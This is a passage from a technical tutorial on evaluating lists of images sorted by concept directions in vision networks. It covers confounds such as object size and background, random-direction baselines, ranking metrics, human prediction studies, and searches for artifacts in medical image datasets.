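Suppose a layer has a grid of 7 by 7 positions and the direction uses the same weights at each. A large car that matches the direction weakly, scoring 1 at each of 30 positions, has a projection of 30. A small car that matches it strongly, scoring 5 at each of 4 positions, has a projection of 20.

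Cosine similarity does not solve the problem. Suppose the activations at every position have the same length. At n of the 49 positions they point exactly along the direction's weights, and at the others they are at right angles to them. If the activations are not pooled, the image's cosine similarity is

n ÷ 49

An object that covers 36 positions scores 0.73, while an identical one that covers 4 scores 0.08.

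Because the projection sums scores over positions, a large background can contribute more than the object. If a car scores 1 at each of 5 positions and the road scores 0.3 at each of 25, the car contributes 5 to the projection and the road contributes 7.5. An empty road can therefore rank above a small car even when the direction matches cars much better than roads at any one position.

When object size affects the ranking, close-ups come first and distant objects last. If object outlines are available, the analyst can plot each image's rank against the share of the frame that the object covers. Otherwise, she can use the cropping test described earlier. To reduce the effect, she can rank images by the highest score at any one position instead of the sum. In the first example, the small car would then score 5 and the large car 1. But a strong response to one unrelated detail could then put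 an image first.

### What the viewer expects to see

Even a poor list of top images can look convincing to someone who knows which concept it is supposed to show. Martin warned about confirmation bias and applied the warning to synthetic images as well.

A clear pattern in the top images can still lead to a mistaken interpretation. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model. One neuron's top sentences at first suggested that it responded to song titles. But its top sentences from a set of 58,645 Wikipedia sentences had nothing to do with song titles, and the top sentences from a collection of books suggested a third interpretation. Many neurons showed a consistent pattern within each dataset, but the pattern changed from one dataset to the next.

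This study used text and single neurons, but the same thing could happen with images and concept directions. The top images for "car" might show sports cars in a pool of advertisements and wet roads in a pool of dashcam footage. Sorting a second pool from a different source is a good way to test an interpretation, because more images from the same source may only repeat the original pattern.

The analyst can guard against her own expectations by writing down alternative explanations, such as "road" or "daylight", before she looks at the list, and deciding which images would distinguish them from "car". She can also show the top and bottom images to a colleague without naming the concept. She would learn more from a response like "city streets" than from the agreement of someone who already expects to see cars.

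### Cross-checks with heat maps and synthetic images

A heat map shows which parts of an image contribute to its score. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues start from φ_hw, the sum of weighted activations at each position, which they also used to train directions on outlines. They add an equal share of the probe's constant b to every position, so the contributions add up to the probe's output, v · z + b. For "car", the maps for the classifier direction often highlighted wheels and stretches of road, which helps explain why street scenes ranked high. The maps also revealed the reliance on the corners for "building".

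*ConEx* (2026) also builds heat maps from mean-difference directions, but its negatives are not random photographs but image regions that show other concepts. Heat maps are approximate at late layers, where each position responds to a large part of the picture. They also show where the network responded without identifying what it responded to. A heat map could highlight a patch of road because of the asphalt, the lane markings or a car's shadow.

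An analyst can make a synthetic image by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to bring the image's activations closer to the concept direction. The result can show features that are missing from the pool. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that synthetic images made with classifier directions had more water around boats and more grass or hay around horses than those made with directions trained on outlines.

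Synthetic images are not reliable enough to establish what a direction represents. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) compared how networks process synthetic and natural images. If a synthetic image explained how a network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat. The paper found that networks mostly processed the two kinds of image along different paths. An analyst who sees grass in a synthetic image for "horse" should therefore add photographs of empty fields and of horses on beaches to the pool, and check how they rank.

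### When an unexpected list is the finding

Nicolson and colleagues say these problems do not mean people should stop using CAVs, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend better checks rather than abandoning the method. Some of the problems can be useful. Nicolson and colleagues deliberately fitted position-dependent directions to study a network trained on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, "stripes left" had a high TCAV score, while the score for "stripes right" was often no different from a random direction's. This showed that the network's response to stripes depended on their position.

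An unexpected sorted list can also be informative once the analyst knows its cause. Suppose empty roads rank high for "car". She can refit the direction with roads equally common among the positive and negative examples, which removes the term (p₊ − p₋)‖r‖² from the earlier formula. If the empty roads fall to the level of other pictures without cars, the original choice of examples caused the problem. If they still rank high, c · r is probably positive, meaning that the network represents cars and roads in overlapping ways.

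## Measuring the ranking against chance, labels and human judgement

After checking her ranking for roads, favoured corners and large objects, an analyst still has only an impression of what the direction captures. Others can check that impression if she compares the ranking with rankings from meaningless directions, with labels, and with predictions by people who have seen only part of the ranking. One comparison isn't enough, because a direction for "road" can easily outperform meaningless directions and still be a poor direction for "car".

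### Any direction produces a top row

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues sorted new images by their projection onto random directions. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left, and those for another shared a round stroke at the top. Photographs sorted with AlexNet also formed rows that seemed meaningful, much like the rows for single neurons. They judged a few rows by eye, so their result doesn't show how often random directions produce such rows. The result is unsurprising because a trained network gives similar pictures similar activation vectors, so the images furthest along any direction are often alike.

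Even an untrained network can rank images in a way that people recognise more often than chance. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) took the 48 images that activated a channel most and the 48 that activated it least, and split each set into two groups of 24. Participants saw one group and chose which of two others, one high and one low, it resembled. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 96% of the time for a network trained on labelled images, 87% for one trained without labels, and 68% for one with untrained weights. A score of 68% for a concept direction would therefore beat chance, but it wouldn't show that the network had learned anything.

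### How high a cosine can be by chance

Suppose v is a random direction in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely. The squared entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. The cosine between v and any fixed activation vector then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

1 ÷ √d

With 2,048 activations, the cosine between an image's activation vector and a random direction has a standard deviation of about 0.022. If the activation vectors were random too, the highest cosine in a pool of 10,000 images would be about 0.085, and a cosine of 0.2 would look like strong evidence of a concept.

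Real activations don't fit this picture. Without centring, the large component that they share can give the whole pool cosines of the same sign. Even after centring, they vary much more along some axes than others. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main axes, the effective number of dimensions is roughly

D = (Σ λᵢ)² ÷ Σ λᵢ²

A direction fitted to images is a combination of their activation vectors, so it tends to lie along the same high-variance axes as the activations. If the direction is the difference between the means of two random sets of photographs, its cosines with centred images have a standard deviation of about 1/√D. When D is 50, the standard deviation is 0.14, and the top image in a large pool could reach a cosine of 0.5 by chance.

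Cosines between random directions average zero, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found an average of 0.36 between pooled mean-difference directions fitted to real concepts. Related concepts account for some of this similarity, but the average is still far too high to judge against the standard deviation of 0.022 for random directions.

The baseline should therefore come from directions fitted in the same way as the real one:

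1. Draw two sets of random photographs, the same sizes as the real positive and negative sets.
2. Fit a direction between them at the same layer, with the same method and the same centring.
3. Sort the same image pool by it.
4. Repeat with fresh photographs at least 19 times.

The baseline list follows the method of Kim and colleagues, with random photographs in place of the concept images. One such list is not enough, given the variability that Wenkmann and Garreau measured.

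Someone else should then mix the real top row with the 19 baseline rows and remove the names. A viewer asked to pick the row that best shows stripes would choose the real one by chance only 5% of the time. Asking which row looks most coherent is a weaker test, because a direction for "fabric" would also pass it.

Random photographs are also a lenient baseline because they come from many settings, while 50 pictures of stripes may all be close-ups from one website. Any set that uniform would give a coherent list. Directions for rival concepts, such as "dotted" and "checked", help rule out uniformity as the explanation. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) similarly counts how many concepts in its collection pick out the images of a given concept with an AUROC of at least 0.65. *FaCT* (2025) measures how consistently a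 concept responds to similar patterns and subtracts the score of a random concept as a baseline.

### Nonsense words as concepts

The natural baseline for directions made from text is text without relevant meaning. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, on models that score an image on a list of named concepts and then classify it from those scores alone. The models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

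The explanation is algebraic. If W_c turns an image's activation vector z into concept scores and W_f turns those scores into class scores, then

W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c) z

This is an ordinary linear classifier, and it doesn't use the names of the concepts. With enough directions, even arbitrary ones, the scores together preserve most of the information in z. When the researchers added a non-linear step before the concept scores, using irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

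The experiment is only indirect evidence about sorting, because it used many directions at once, while a sorted list uses one. It does show that a model's ability to classify well from a set of directions is not a reason to trust a list sorted by one of them.

A second measurement in the same paper is closer to sorting. Tapli and colleagues took each image's 100 highest concept scores, converted them to probabilities and computed their entropy. Entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of ln 100, or 4.61, when all 100 are equally probable. It averaged 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.57 for random strings. The random strings barely stood out from one another, but one still ranked first for every image. An analyst who sorts images by the phrase "red food" can also sort them by a few random strings and compare the top-ranked images.

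### Precision, average precision and AUROC

Labels allow her to score the whole order. Suppose ten images include four with the concept, at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 7.

Precision at k is the share of the top k images that have the concept. If two of the top three images have it, precision at 3 is 0.67. The measure matches what a viewer sees in the top row, but it leaves out everything below rank k.

Average precision takes the precision at the rank of each image with the concept and averages the results:

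(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/7) ÷ 4 = 0.83

AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one image with the concept and one without, in which the image with the concept ranks higher. Four images with the concept and six without make 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The images with the concept at ranks 1 and 2 each outrank all six images without it, the one at rank 4 outranks five, and the one at rank 7 outranks three, so AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83.

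These figures are less impressive than they look, because a random order of ten images reaches an AUROC of 20/24 or higher about 6% of the time and has an expected average precision of 0.53. With 100 images of each kind, a random order would usually have an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58. Directions fitted to random photographs can score further from 0.5, and the 19 baseline directions show how much further. A direction that happens to separate indoor from outdoor scenes, for example, will rank cars well above or well below other images.

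Average precision and AUROC can differ widely when the concept is rare. In the earlier example of 100 concept images among 10,000, with the two groups' average scores three standard deviations apart, AUROC is 0.98, but about 37 of the top 100 images lack the concept and average precision is only 0.68. AUROC is easier to compare between pools because it doesn't depend on how common the concept is. Average precision better reflects what a person sees when reading down from the top, but it is hard to interpret without the concept's share of the pool, because a random order of a large pool would score roughly that share.

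### Checking whether the name is too broad or too narrow

A wrong name can also get a good score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of measuring how well a name fits a neuron or a direction. They either removed half of the concept's labels at random, to imitate a name that is too narrow, or doubled the number of labels by adding random ones, to imitate a name that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases.

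The effect can be calculated for a direction that ranks 100 dogs above 9,900 other images. The narrow label covers a random half of the dogs, such as the black ones if the direction ignores colour. The broad label covers all the dogs and 100 other animals, which the direction ranks no higher than the rest of the non-dog images.

| Label | Precision at 50 | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
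| Dog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Black dog | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.997 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

Precision at 50 can't distinguish a "dog" direction from an "animal" direction, and AUROC hardly distinguishes "dog" from "black dog". Average precision drops sharply in both cases.

The published results follow the same pattern. The share of strongly activating images that fit the name, called precision at k here, never fell when the researchers added labels. Two variants of AUROC each failed one of the two checks. Of two measures based on precision and recall, one passed both checks and the other failed only in a theoretical case where half the images had the concept.

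Oikarinen and colleagues then used neurons whose function they already knew to test how reliably each measure scored correct names above incorrect ones. On a scale where random guessing gives about 0 and a perfect measure gives 1, the ordinary correlation between activations and labels did best, at 0.88, while precision at k reached 0.67. Correlation is therefore a useful addition to average precision and can be computed in one line of code.

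Labelling only the top images and a random handful can be misleading. When half the sample came from the top, correlation no longer detected names that were too broad. If labelling the whole pool is too expensive, the analyst should label a random sample of it. For a rare concept, she can label more images near the top if she weights each image by how many images in the pool it represents.

A strict threshold can help distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. *Look, Listen and Learn* (2017) trained a network to match video images with sound, then looked for units whose top five images included at least four from the same class of activity. Ten of the 34 classes had such a unit among the network's 512, compared with one class in an untrained network. This difference is much clearer than the one between 96% and 68% in the other study's matching task, although the two studies used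 different networks.

### Swapped backgrounds

Labels don't show why an image ranks high, and probes never trained on the concept can score well on ordinary test images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore made the test images harder. They used outlines of the objects to replace the backgrounds with random images that did not contain the concept, so a probe for "horse" could no longer rely on pasture. The table gives their average results over 148 kinds of object, where guessing would score 50%. The last two columns use measures explained below.

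| Direction | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, swapped backgrounds | Segmentation score | Robustness to swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Mean difference, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.913 |
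| Trained on outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |

The classifier direction's score fell 28 points, to barely above chance. The score of the direction trained on outlines fell four points, to 59%, which is higher than the classifier direction's but still poor. So most of the classifier direction's gain on ordinary images depended on backgrounds.

Some of the loss may have other causes. A horse pasted onto a kitchen has unnatural edges and lighting, and the network may represent it badly whichever direction the analyst uses. Accuracy also depends on a cut-off. Suppose images with the concept score 2 on average and images without it score 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A cut-off at 1 then gives an accuracy of 84%. If pasting lowers every score by 1.5, accuracy falls to 65%, but the order of the images, and hence AUROC, stays the same.

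AUROC on the edited images is therefore a better measure to report for a sorted list. The images without the concept also need editing, with other objects pasted onto the same backgrounds. Otherwise, the cut edges alone could separate the two groups. Unedited photographs of horses on beaches and of empty pastures avoid this problem, if the analyst can find enough of them.

### Where the score comes from

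The segmentation score measures how much of the evidence for a concept lies on the object. It uses only the positive contributions in the heat map described earlier, and for one image it is

S = Σ m_hw φ⁺_hw ÷ Σ φ⁺_hw

where φ⁺ is a position's contribution, or 0 if that is negative, and the mask m is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. If a car contributes 0.6 at each of 10 positions and the road contributes 0.3 at each of 20, both add up to 6, so S is 0.5. Averaging over images gives the figures in the table. Even for directions trained on outlines, less than a quarter of the positive evidence came from the object itself.

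Small objects can't easily score high, so a low score isn't necessarily bad. If the positive contributions were spread evenly over the image, S would equal the share of the frame that the object covers. A score of 0.16 is therefore good for objects that cover 5% of the frame but bad for those that cover 30%. The analyst should report the objects' average share of the frame next to the score, and allow for the blur of heat maps at late layers.

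The robustness score asks how far a harmless change to the image moves it along the direction. Let Δz be the change in the activation vector after flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or swapping its background. With v of length 1, the score is

R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| ÷ ‖Δz‖

R is 1 if the change is always at right angles to the direction, and 0 if it is always exactly along it. For nearly every method, swapping backgrounds lowered R more than the other changes did, which fits the accuracy results.

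A high absolute value is not very reassuring, because a meaningless direction can score even higher. An unpooled activation vector here has about 100,000 dimensions, and in a space that large a random direction is almost at right angles to any Δz. It would score about 0.997, compared with 0.938 for the classifier direction. This may also help to explain an odd result in the paper, where mean-difference directions became less robust with more training images. Averaging over more images reduces the random part of the direction, which is the part that scores so well. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues instead attribute the result to these directions moving into regions where more concepts can interfere.

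For sorting, a more direct measure is the change in projection, |v · Δz|, compared with the spread of projections in the pool. If flipping an image typically shifts its projection by a twentieth of a standard deviation, the order will hardly change. The edit must also leave the concept intact, since the projection onto a "red" direction should change when the colour is removed.

### Asking people to predict the scores

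Viewers who understand what a direction responds to should be able to predict its scores on new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this for the feature maps of Inception V1. Participants saw reference photographs from the top and bottom of a feature map's list, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. They were right 92% of the time. When the reference photographs were replaced with synthetic ones, they were right 82% of the time, and with no reference images they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

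Showing fewer images made the task harder, and accuracy was 73% with a single top photograph. This is a reason to show at least nine images from each end of a list. Experts did no better than lay people, so an analyst can recruit viewers who know nothing about neural networks.

The 92% is close to a best case, because the researchers also picked the new photographs from the extremes, to find an upper limit on how helpful the images could be. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with nine networks and more than 130,000 responses. Accuracy with photographs was about 80%, and newer, larger networks were no easier to understand. For two of the networks, they also drew the new images from less extreme parts of the list. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile of activation and fell further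 at the 95th and 85th. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not always easy to predict at these lower percentiles. A viewer can therefore learn what the top of a list looks like and still be unable to order the images just below it.

Another flaw in the task is that participants can beat chance without useful top images. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the top images with images from the exact middle of the list, which carry almost no information about the feature. Participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could use the bottom images to rule out the wrong answer. Correcting for these baselines reverses the order of the two models in the 2023 study. ResNet50 had the higher raw score, 83% against 80%, but the transformer was further above its baseline.

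Until 2026, these experiments all tested single network units. Colin and colleagues then tested directions found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large set. These directions are closer to concept directions than neurons are, although nobody chooses the concepts in advance. For each direction, viewers saw the nine top-ranked images with heat maps, along with a synthetic image. One group then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph, and another group described the feature in words.

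The study covered six vision transformers and 377 participants. On a scale where chance is 50, participants' clicks scored 86 for a network trained on labelled images but only 71 for DINOv2, a widely used model trained without labels. Yet participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though their descriptions of those features agreed least. Features confined to a small part of the image were easier to locate and describe. An analyst should therefore not treat a colleague's confidence as evidence, especially for a direction that responds to whole scenes.

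A computer can stand in for viewers when there are hundreds of directions to screen. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) used a standard measure of visual similarity to choose whichever new image looked more like the top-ranked images. These choices predicted people's choices with an AUROC of up to 0.71, but only in early layers of ResNet50. Most concept directions come from later layers, so this method is at best a way to decide which lists people should look at first.

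Viewers who have seen the top images for "car" could predict the scores perfectly by looking for roads, so to test a concept direction, the prediction task also needs a second group that makes the same predictions from the word "car" alone. If the images help much more than the word does, the direction probably responds to something that the word leaves out. A third group, shown only images from the middle of the list, provides the baseline. With 100 answers, guessing gives 60% or more only about 3% of the time, but answers from the same person or about the same image aren't independent, so it is better to use many people and many images. Ratings of how typical an image is measure something different and can't replace these predictions.

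### A minimum set of checks to report

A reader can judge a sorted list if the analyst reports the following with it:

1. The size and source of the image pool, the share of its images that have the concept, and confirmation that none of them helped to fit the direction.
2. Average precision and AUROC, with their range over at least five refits using fresh negatives.
3. The same two figures for at least 19 directions fitted to random photographs and for one or two rival concepts.
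4. AUROC on images that separate the concept from its usual background, either edited or found.
5. Images chosen by a program from the top, middle and bottom of the list, with the description given by someone who did not know the concept's name.

The first three tests need only labels and computing time. If the analyst can run only one more, the fourth is usually the most informative, because a direction that depends on backgrounds can pass all the others. The prediction task is worth running when she wants to claim that people can understand the direction. In that case, she should include image pairs from the middle of the list.

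## Finding flawed data with the ranking: medical images and other uses

An analyst can also use a concept direction to search a large dataset for problems. If a few images contain a ruler or a watermark that could mislead a network, sorting the dataset by a direction fitted to them should put similar images at the top, where a person can check them. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) does this with photographs of skin lesions, images of the gut and chest radiographs.

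### How rulers and band-aids mislead a network

Medical images often contain artifacts, which are features that are irrelevant to the diagnosis but tend to appear with it. In ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, rulers and ink marks often appear beside malignant lesions and colourful band-aids beside benign ones. In HyperKvasir, which has 10,662 images of the digestive tract, insertion tubes appear mostly in images without disease. In CheXpert, a collection of chest radiographs, pacemakers are more common in patients with an enlarged heart. A network trained on such images can learn to recognise the artifact instead of the disease, and may then classify a melanoma as benign because it has a band-aid next to it.

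To measure how much an artifact can harm a classifier, Pahde and colleagues added one to their training data. They put a black circle, like the edge of the view through a microscope, on 20% of the melanoma images and trained a ResNet50 on the altered dataset. The network classified 87% of ordinary test images correctly. When every test image had the circle, accuracy fell to 28%, and the network diagnosed melanoma in 85% of the images that showed some other lesion. They also stamped a time on 10% of the gut images that showed disease and brightened 10% of the radiographs that showed an enlarged heart.

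### The labelling loop

To remove an artifact's influence, researchers usually need to know which images contain it. Their procedure for finding those images has five steps:

1. Find a few affected images and label them.
2. Fit a direction that separates them from the other images.
3. Score all images without the artifact label by their projection onto this direction.
4. Have a person inspect the highest-scoring images and correct their labels.
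5. Refit the direction with the new labels, and repeat until the labels stop changing.

The researchers first looked for images that the network classified in an unusual way. They calculated how much each of the network's channels contributed to the classification of each image, then grouped images with similar contributions. Among the melanoma images, those with rulers formed a separate group. Grouping heat maps of the pixels instead revealed the black circles, which are always in the same place, but not the rulers.

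In steps 2 and 3, they pooled the activations by taking each channel's maximum, so it should matter less whether a ruler crosses the whole frame or only shows at its edge.

At the start of the loop, affected images that nobody has found yet still count as unaffected. If the analyst uses one as a negative example, the direction shifts away from that image and the image's score drops. Splitting the dataset into five parts, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

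### Why they chose classifier directions

The researchers used SVM directions for this search, although they had found in *Navigating Neural Space* that mean-difference directions were more faithful. They reasoned that a search only needs to rank affected images above unaffected ones, which classifiers generally do better.

The 2025 experiment did not include mean-difference directions, so it doesn't show how much the choice of direction improved the ranking. The researchers recommend the mean difference for correcting the network afterwards.

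### How well the directions found the artifacts

The retrieval test covered six image artifacts. Band-aids, rulers and pacemakers were already in the images, and the researchers added circles, timestamps and extra brightness. They fitted directions at several layers of VGG16 and ResNet50, then used them to rank test images not used for fitting. For comparison, they ranked the same images by the single neuron that did best on a separate validation set.

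The table gives the average precision for the direction, followed by that for the neuron.

| Layer | Band-aid | Ruler | Pacemaker | Circle | Timestamp | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, layer 4 | 0.99 / 0.44 | 0.85 / 0.31 | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.85 / 0.29 | 0.97 / 0.04 |
| VGG16, layer 7 | 1.00 / 0.31 | 0.92 / 0.40 | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.86 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.98 / 0.04 |
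| VGG16, layer 10 | 1.00 / 0.29 | 0.93 / 0.68 | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 1.00 / 0.12 |
| VGG16, layer 13 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.88 / 0.56 | 0.82 / 0.41 | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.43 / 0.83 | 1.00 / 0.47 |
| ResNet50, block 1 | 1.00 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.24 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.92 / 0.17 | 0.87 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 0.73 |
| ResNet50, block 2 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.90 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.22 | 0.91 / 0.29 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.59 |
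| ResNet50, block 3 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.70 | 0.83 / 0.20 | 0.86 / 0.26 | 0.96 / 0.83 | 1.00 / 0.92 |
| ResNet50, block 4 | 1.00 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.54 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.90 |

The direction did better in 44 of the 48 comparisons. The gap was often large, especially for band-aids and brightness in VGG16, where no single neuron was a good detector. This result is expected if the network spreads its response to an artifact over many neurons.

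The choice of layer can make a large difference, as it did for pacemakers. At layer 4 of VGG16, the pacemaker direction had an AUROC of 0.70, and most of the top images had no pacemaker label. At layer 10, the AUROC was 0.98. In ResNet50, it rose from 0.76 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Early layers detect simple patterns, which may not be enough to tell a pacemaker's wires from ribs and other lines in a radiograph. Brightness, a much simpler property, was easy to detect at every layer.

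Later layers were not always better. The timestamp direction in VGG16 had its highest average precision at layer 4 and its lowest, 0.43, at layer 13, where a single neuron scored 0.83. The neuron and the direction had almost equal AUROCs at that layer, 0.97 and 0.98, so AUROC alone would not have shown the large difference at the top of the list.

A single neuron also ranked images clearly better than the SVM for pacemakers in the last block of ResNet50, possibly because one channel there had specialised in pacemakers, while the SVM also gave some weight to about 2,000 others. An analyst with enough labelled images should therefore compare several layers and the best single neuron by their average precision on held-out images.

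The researchers also tested the last layer of a vision transformer. Its direction for pacemakers had an average precision of only 0.47, but its directions for the other five artifacts all reached at least 0.83.

### Missed labels near the top

Pahde and colleagues then plotted the projections of images with and without each artifact label, and looked at images at the 1st and 99th percentiles of both groups. For rulers and pacemakers, the images at the 99th percentile of the unlabelled group contained the artifact, which earlier annotators had missed. The same was true of an image with barely visible ink marks on skin.

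In the circle and timestamp tests, the researchers knew which images they had altered. The unaltered images at the 99th percentile contained natural artifacts that looked similar. The test counted these images as errors because they had not been altered, even though they were the right kind of image for the ranking to find.

Missing labels therefore make average precision look worse than it is. Suppose five radiographs show a pacemaker and rank in the first five places, but the top one has no pacemaker label. The calculation then includes only the other four:

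(1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/5) ÷ 4 = 0.68

With the correct label, it would be 1. If average precision rises after a round of corrections, part of the increase may come from better test labels rather than a better direction. Recalculating the earlier scores with the corrected labels allows a fair comparison between rounds.

In the loop, people review only images without the artifact label, so the process won't correct a label given to an unaffected image. The analyst can look for such mislabelled images at the bottom of the labelled group, although images with a small or partly hidden artifact can also rank there.

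### What the loop leaves to people

The loop needs examples to start, and searching for unusual images doesn't always provide them, because the network's response to a common artifact may not look unusual. For instance, gut images showing insertion tubes formed a recognisable group but not an outlying one. The researchers found the tubes more easily with a method that divides a class into typical groups and shows sample images from each.

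Someone also has to decide whether a feature is an artifact. An unusual group may show a rare but genuine sign of disease, and some artifacts have medical meaning without affecting the diagnosis. Pahde and colleagues therefore want medical experts to review the groups and the high-scoring images.

The images that the loop finds tend to resemble the first examples. If those all show white paper rulers, transparent plastic ones may stay far down the list, and the labels can stop changing while many rulers remain unlabelled. The analyst can check for missed rulers by inspecting a random sample of the uninspected images. If a sample of 300 contains no rulers, the analyst can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the remaining images contain one.

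The published results don't show how much work the loop saves. The researchers say it reduces manual labelling, but they didn't measure the time people spent or report how many rounds they needed or how many labels they corrected. The retrieval test evaluated the fitted directions, not the whole loop run from a handful of examples.

Accurate labels can be used to correct the network. In one method, the researchers trained the ResNet50 further, adding a penalty whenever a step along the artifact's direction would change its output. Accuracy on images with the black circle rose from 28% to 76%, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

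A cruder method removes the artifact's direction from the activations without further training. Applying it to every image cut VGG16's accuracy on ordinary skin images from 85% to 42%, but applying it only when an image seemed to contain the artifact avoided almost all of this loss. The researchers added the artifacts themselves in these tests, so the results don't show how well correction works with labels from the loop.

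### Searching biopsy images with sliders

*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes SMILY, an earlier prototype that takes an image of a patient's tissue and finds similar images from past cases. Pathologists could move a slider that used a concept direction to adjust the search toward more or less of a concept, such as fused glands, which help to distinguish grades of prostate cancer.

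The slider adds a multiple λ of the concept direction v to the activation vector q of the patient's image, and the tool then looks for the nearest neighbours of the new point. If it uses Euclidean distance, the squared distance to another image's activation vector a is

‖a − q − λv‖² = ‖a − q‖² − 2λ a · v + constant

The constant is the same for every image in the collection, so the order depends on similarity to the patient's image and projection onto the concept direction, with λ setting the balance between them. At λ = 0, only similarity counts. When λ is very high, the projection dominates, and the results are close to an ordinary list sorted by projection.

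In a test with four concepts and 40 starting images, pathologists rated how strongly the concept appeared in the results, without knowing which came from the slider. The average rating was 5.4 out of 7 with the slider and 2.6 without it, and the concept was more prominent with the slider in 99% of cases.

Another pathologist saw the images without the concepts' names and identified most of the concepts correctly, but also named three other features for fused glands. The slider for fused glands, at its highest setting, sometimes returned harmless connective tissue with small dots that looked similar.

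The negative direction also confused pathologists. When they asked for less of "fused glands", they expected separate glands but sometimes got tissue with no glands. Cai and colleagues solved this by using images of the opposite concept as negative examples.

They also found that directions fitted to 20 labelled images had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with directions fitted to all the labelled images for the same concept. This is encouraging for searches that start with few examples, but the full set came from only 100 images. If it included the 20, the overlap would have raised the similarity.

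Twelve pathologists then compared SMILY with a conventional image search. They rated the images SMILY found as more useful (4.7 versus 3.7 out of 7), but their diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the two tools. SMILY also let them crop the image or pick good examples from the results, so the higher ratings can't be attributed to the sliders alone.

### Finding images with phrases

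Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) searched for images that met several conditions at once in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, the longer version of their work on directions made from text. They found that searching with a single phrase, such as "a dog on the beach at sunset", worked poorly because CLIP gives some words more weight than others and often ignores negations. Instead, they scored images separately for "dog", "on the beach" and "at sunset", and kept those that passed a threshold for each. To exclude a concept, they required a low score for it.

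This method found images of skis without snow or people, and of orange cats outdoors. The evidence is a few successful examples, with no count of the matching images the method missed. The suggested threshold of three standard deviations above the mean can also be too strict for common concepts. At most a tenth of any set of scores can be that high, but more than a tenth of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so a search for "dog" would miss some dogs.

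Moayeri and colleagues also used the scores to compare whole datasets. Images from ObjectNet, a collection photographed in people's homes, scored significantly higher for "indoors" than ImageNet images did. The researchers already knew about this difference, so the comparison only tested the method. They suggest tracking many concepts this way once a network is in use, to find out why it has started to fail.

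Sorting images can reveal that a direction responds to something other than what its phrase describes. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* used CLIP's scores for thousands of words to fit directions in models that process images and text. For skin images, the top results for "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (spots caused by bleeding under the skin) showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists often use to mark a lesion for biopsy. The top results for "hair" were mostly scalps.

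To test what the sorted images had suggested, the researchers added purple dots to artificial images of healthy skin. The dots made one of the models more likely to call the images malignant. When the researchers gave the model some labelled examples beforehand, the dots still had this effect on darker skin but not on lighter skin.

### Auditing a dataset without choosing the concepts first

To use example images or phrases, the analyst must have a particular problem in mind. ConceptScope, which Choi and Lim used to find the beach scenes among ImageNet's leatherback turtles, instead uses a sparse autoencoder to learn a large set of features from the images. It then looks for features that are unusually strong in one class but not needed to recognise it.

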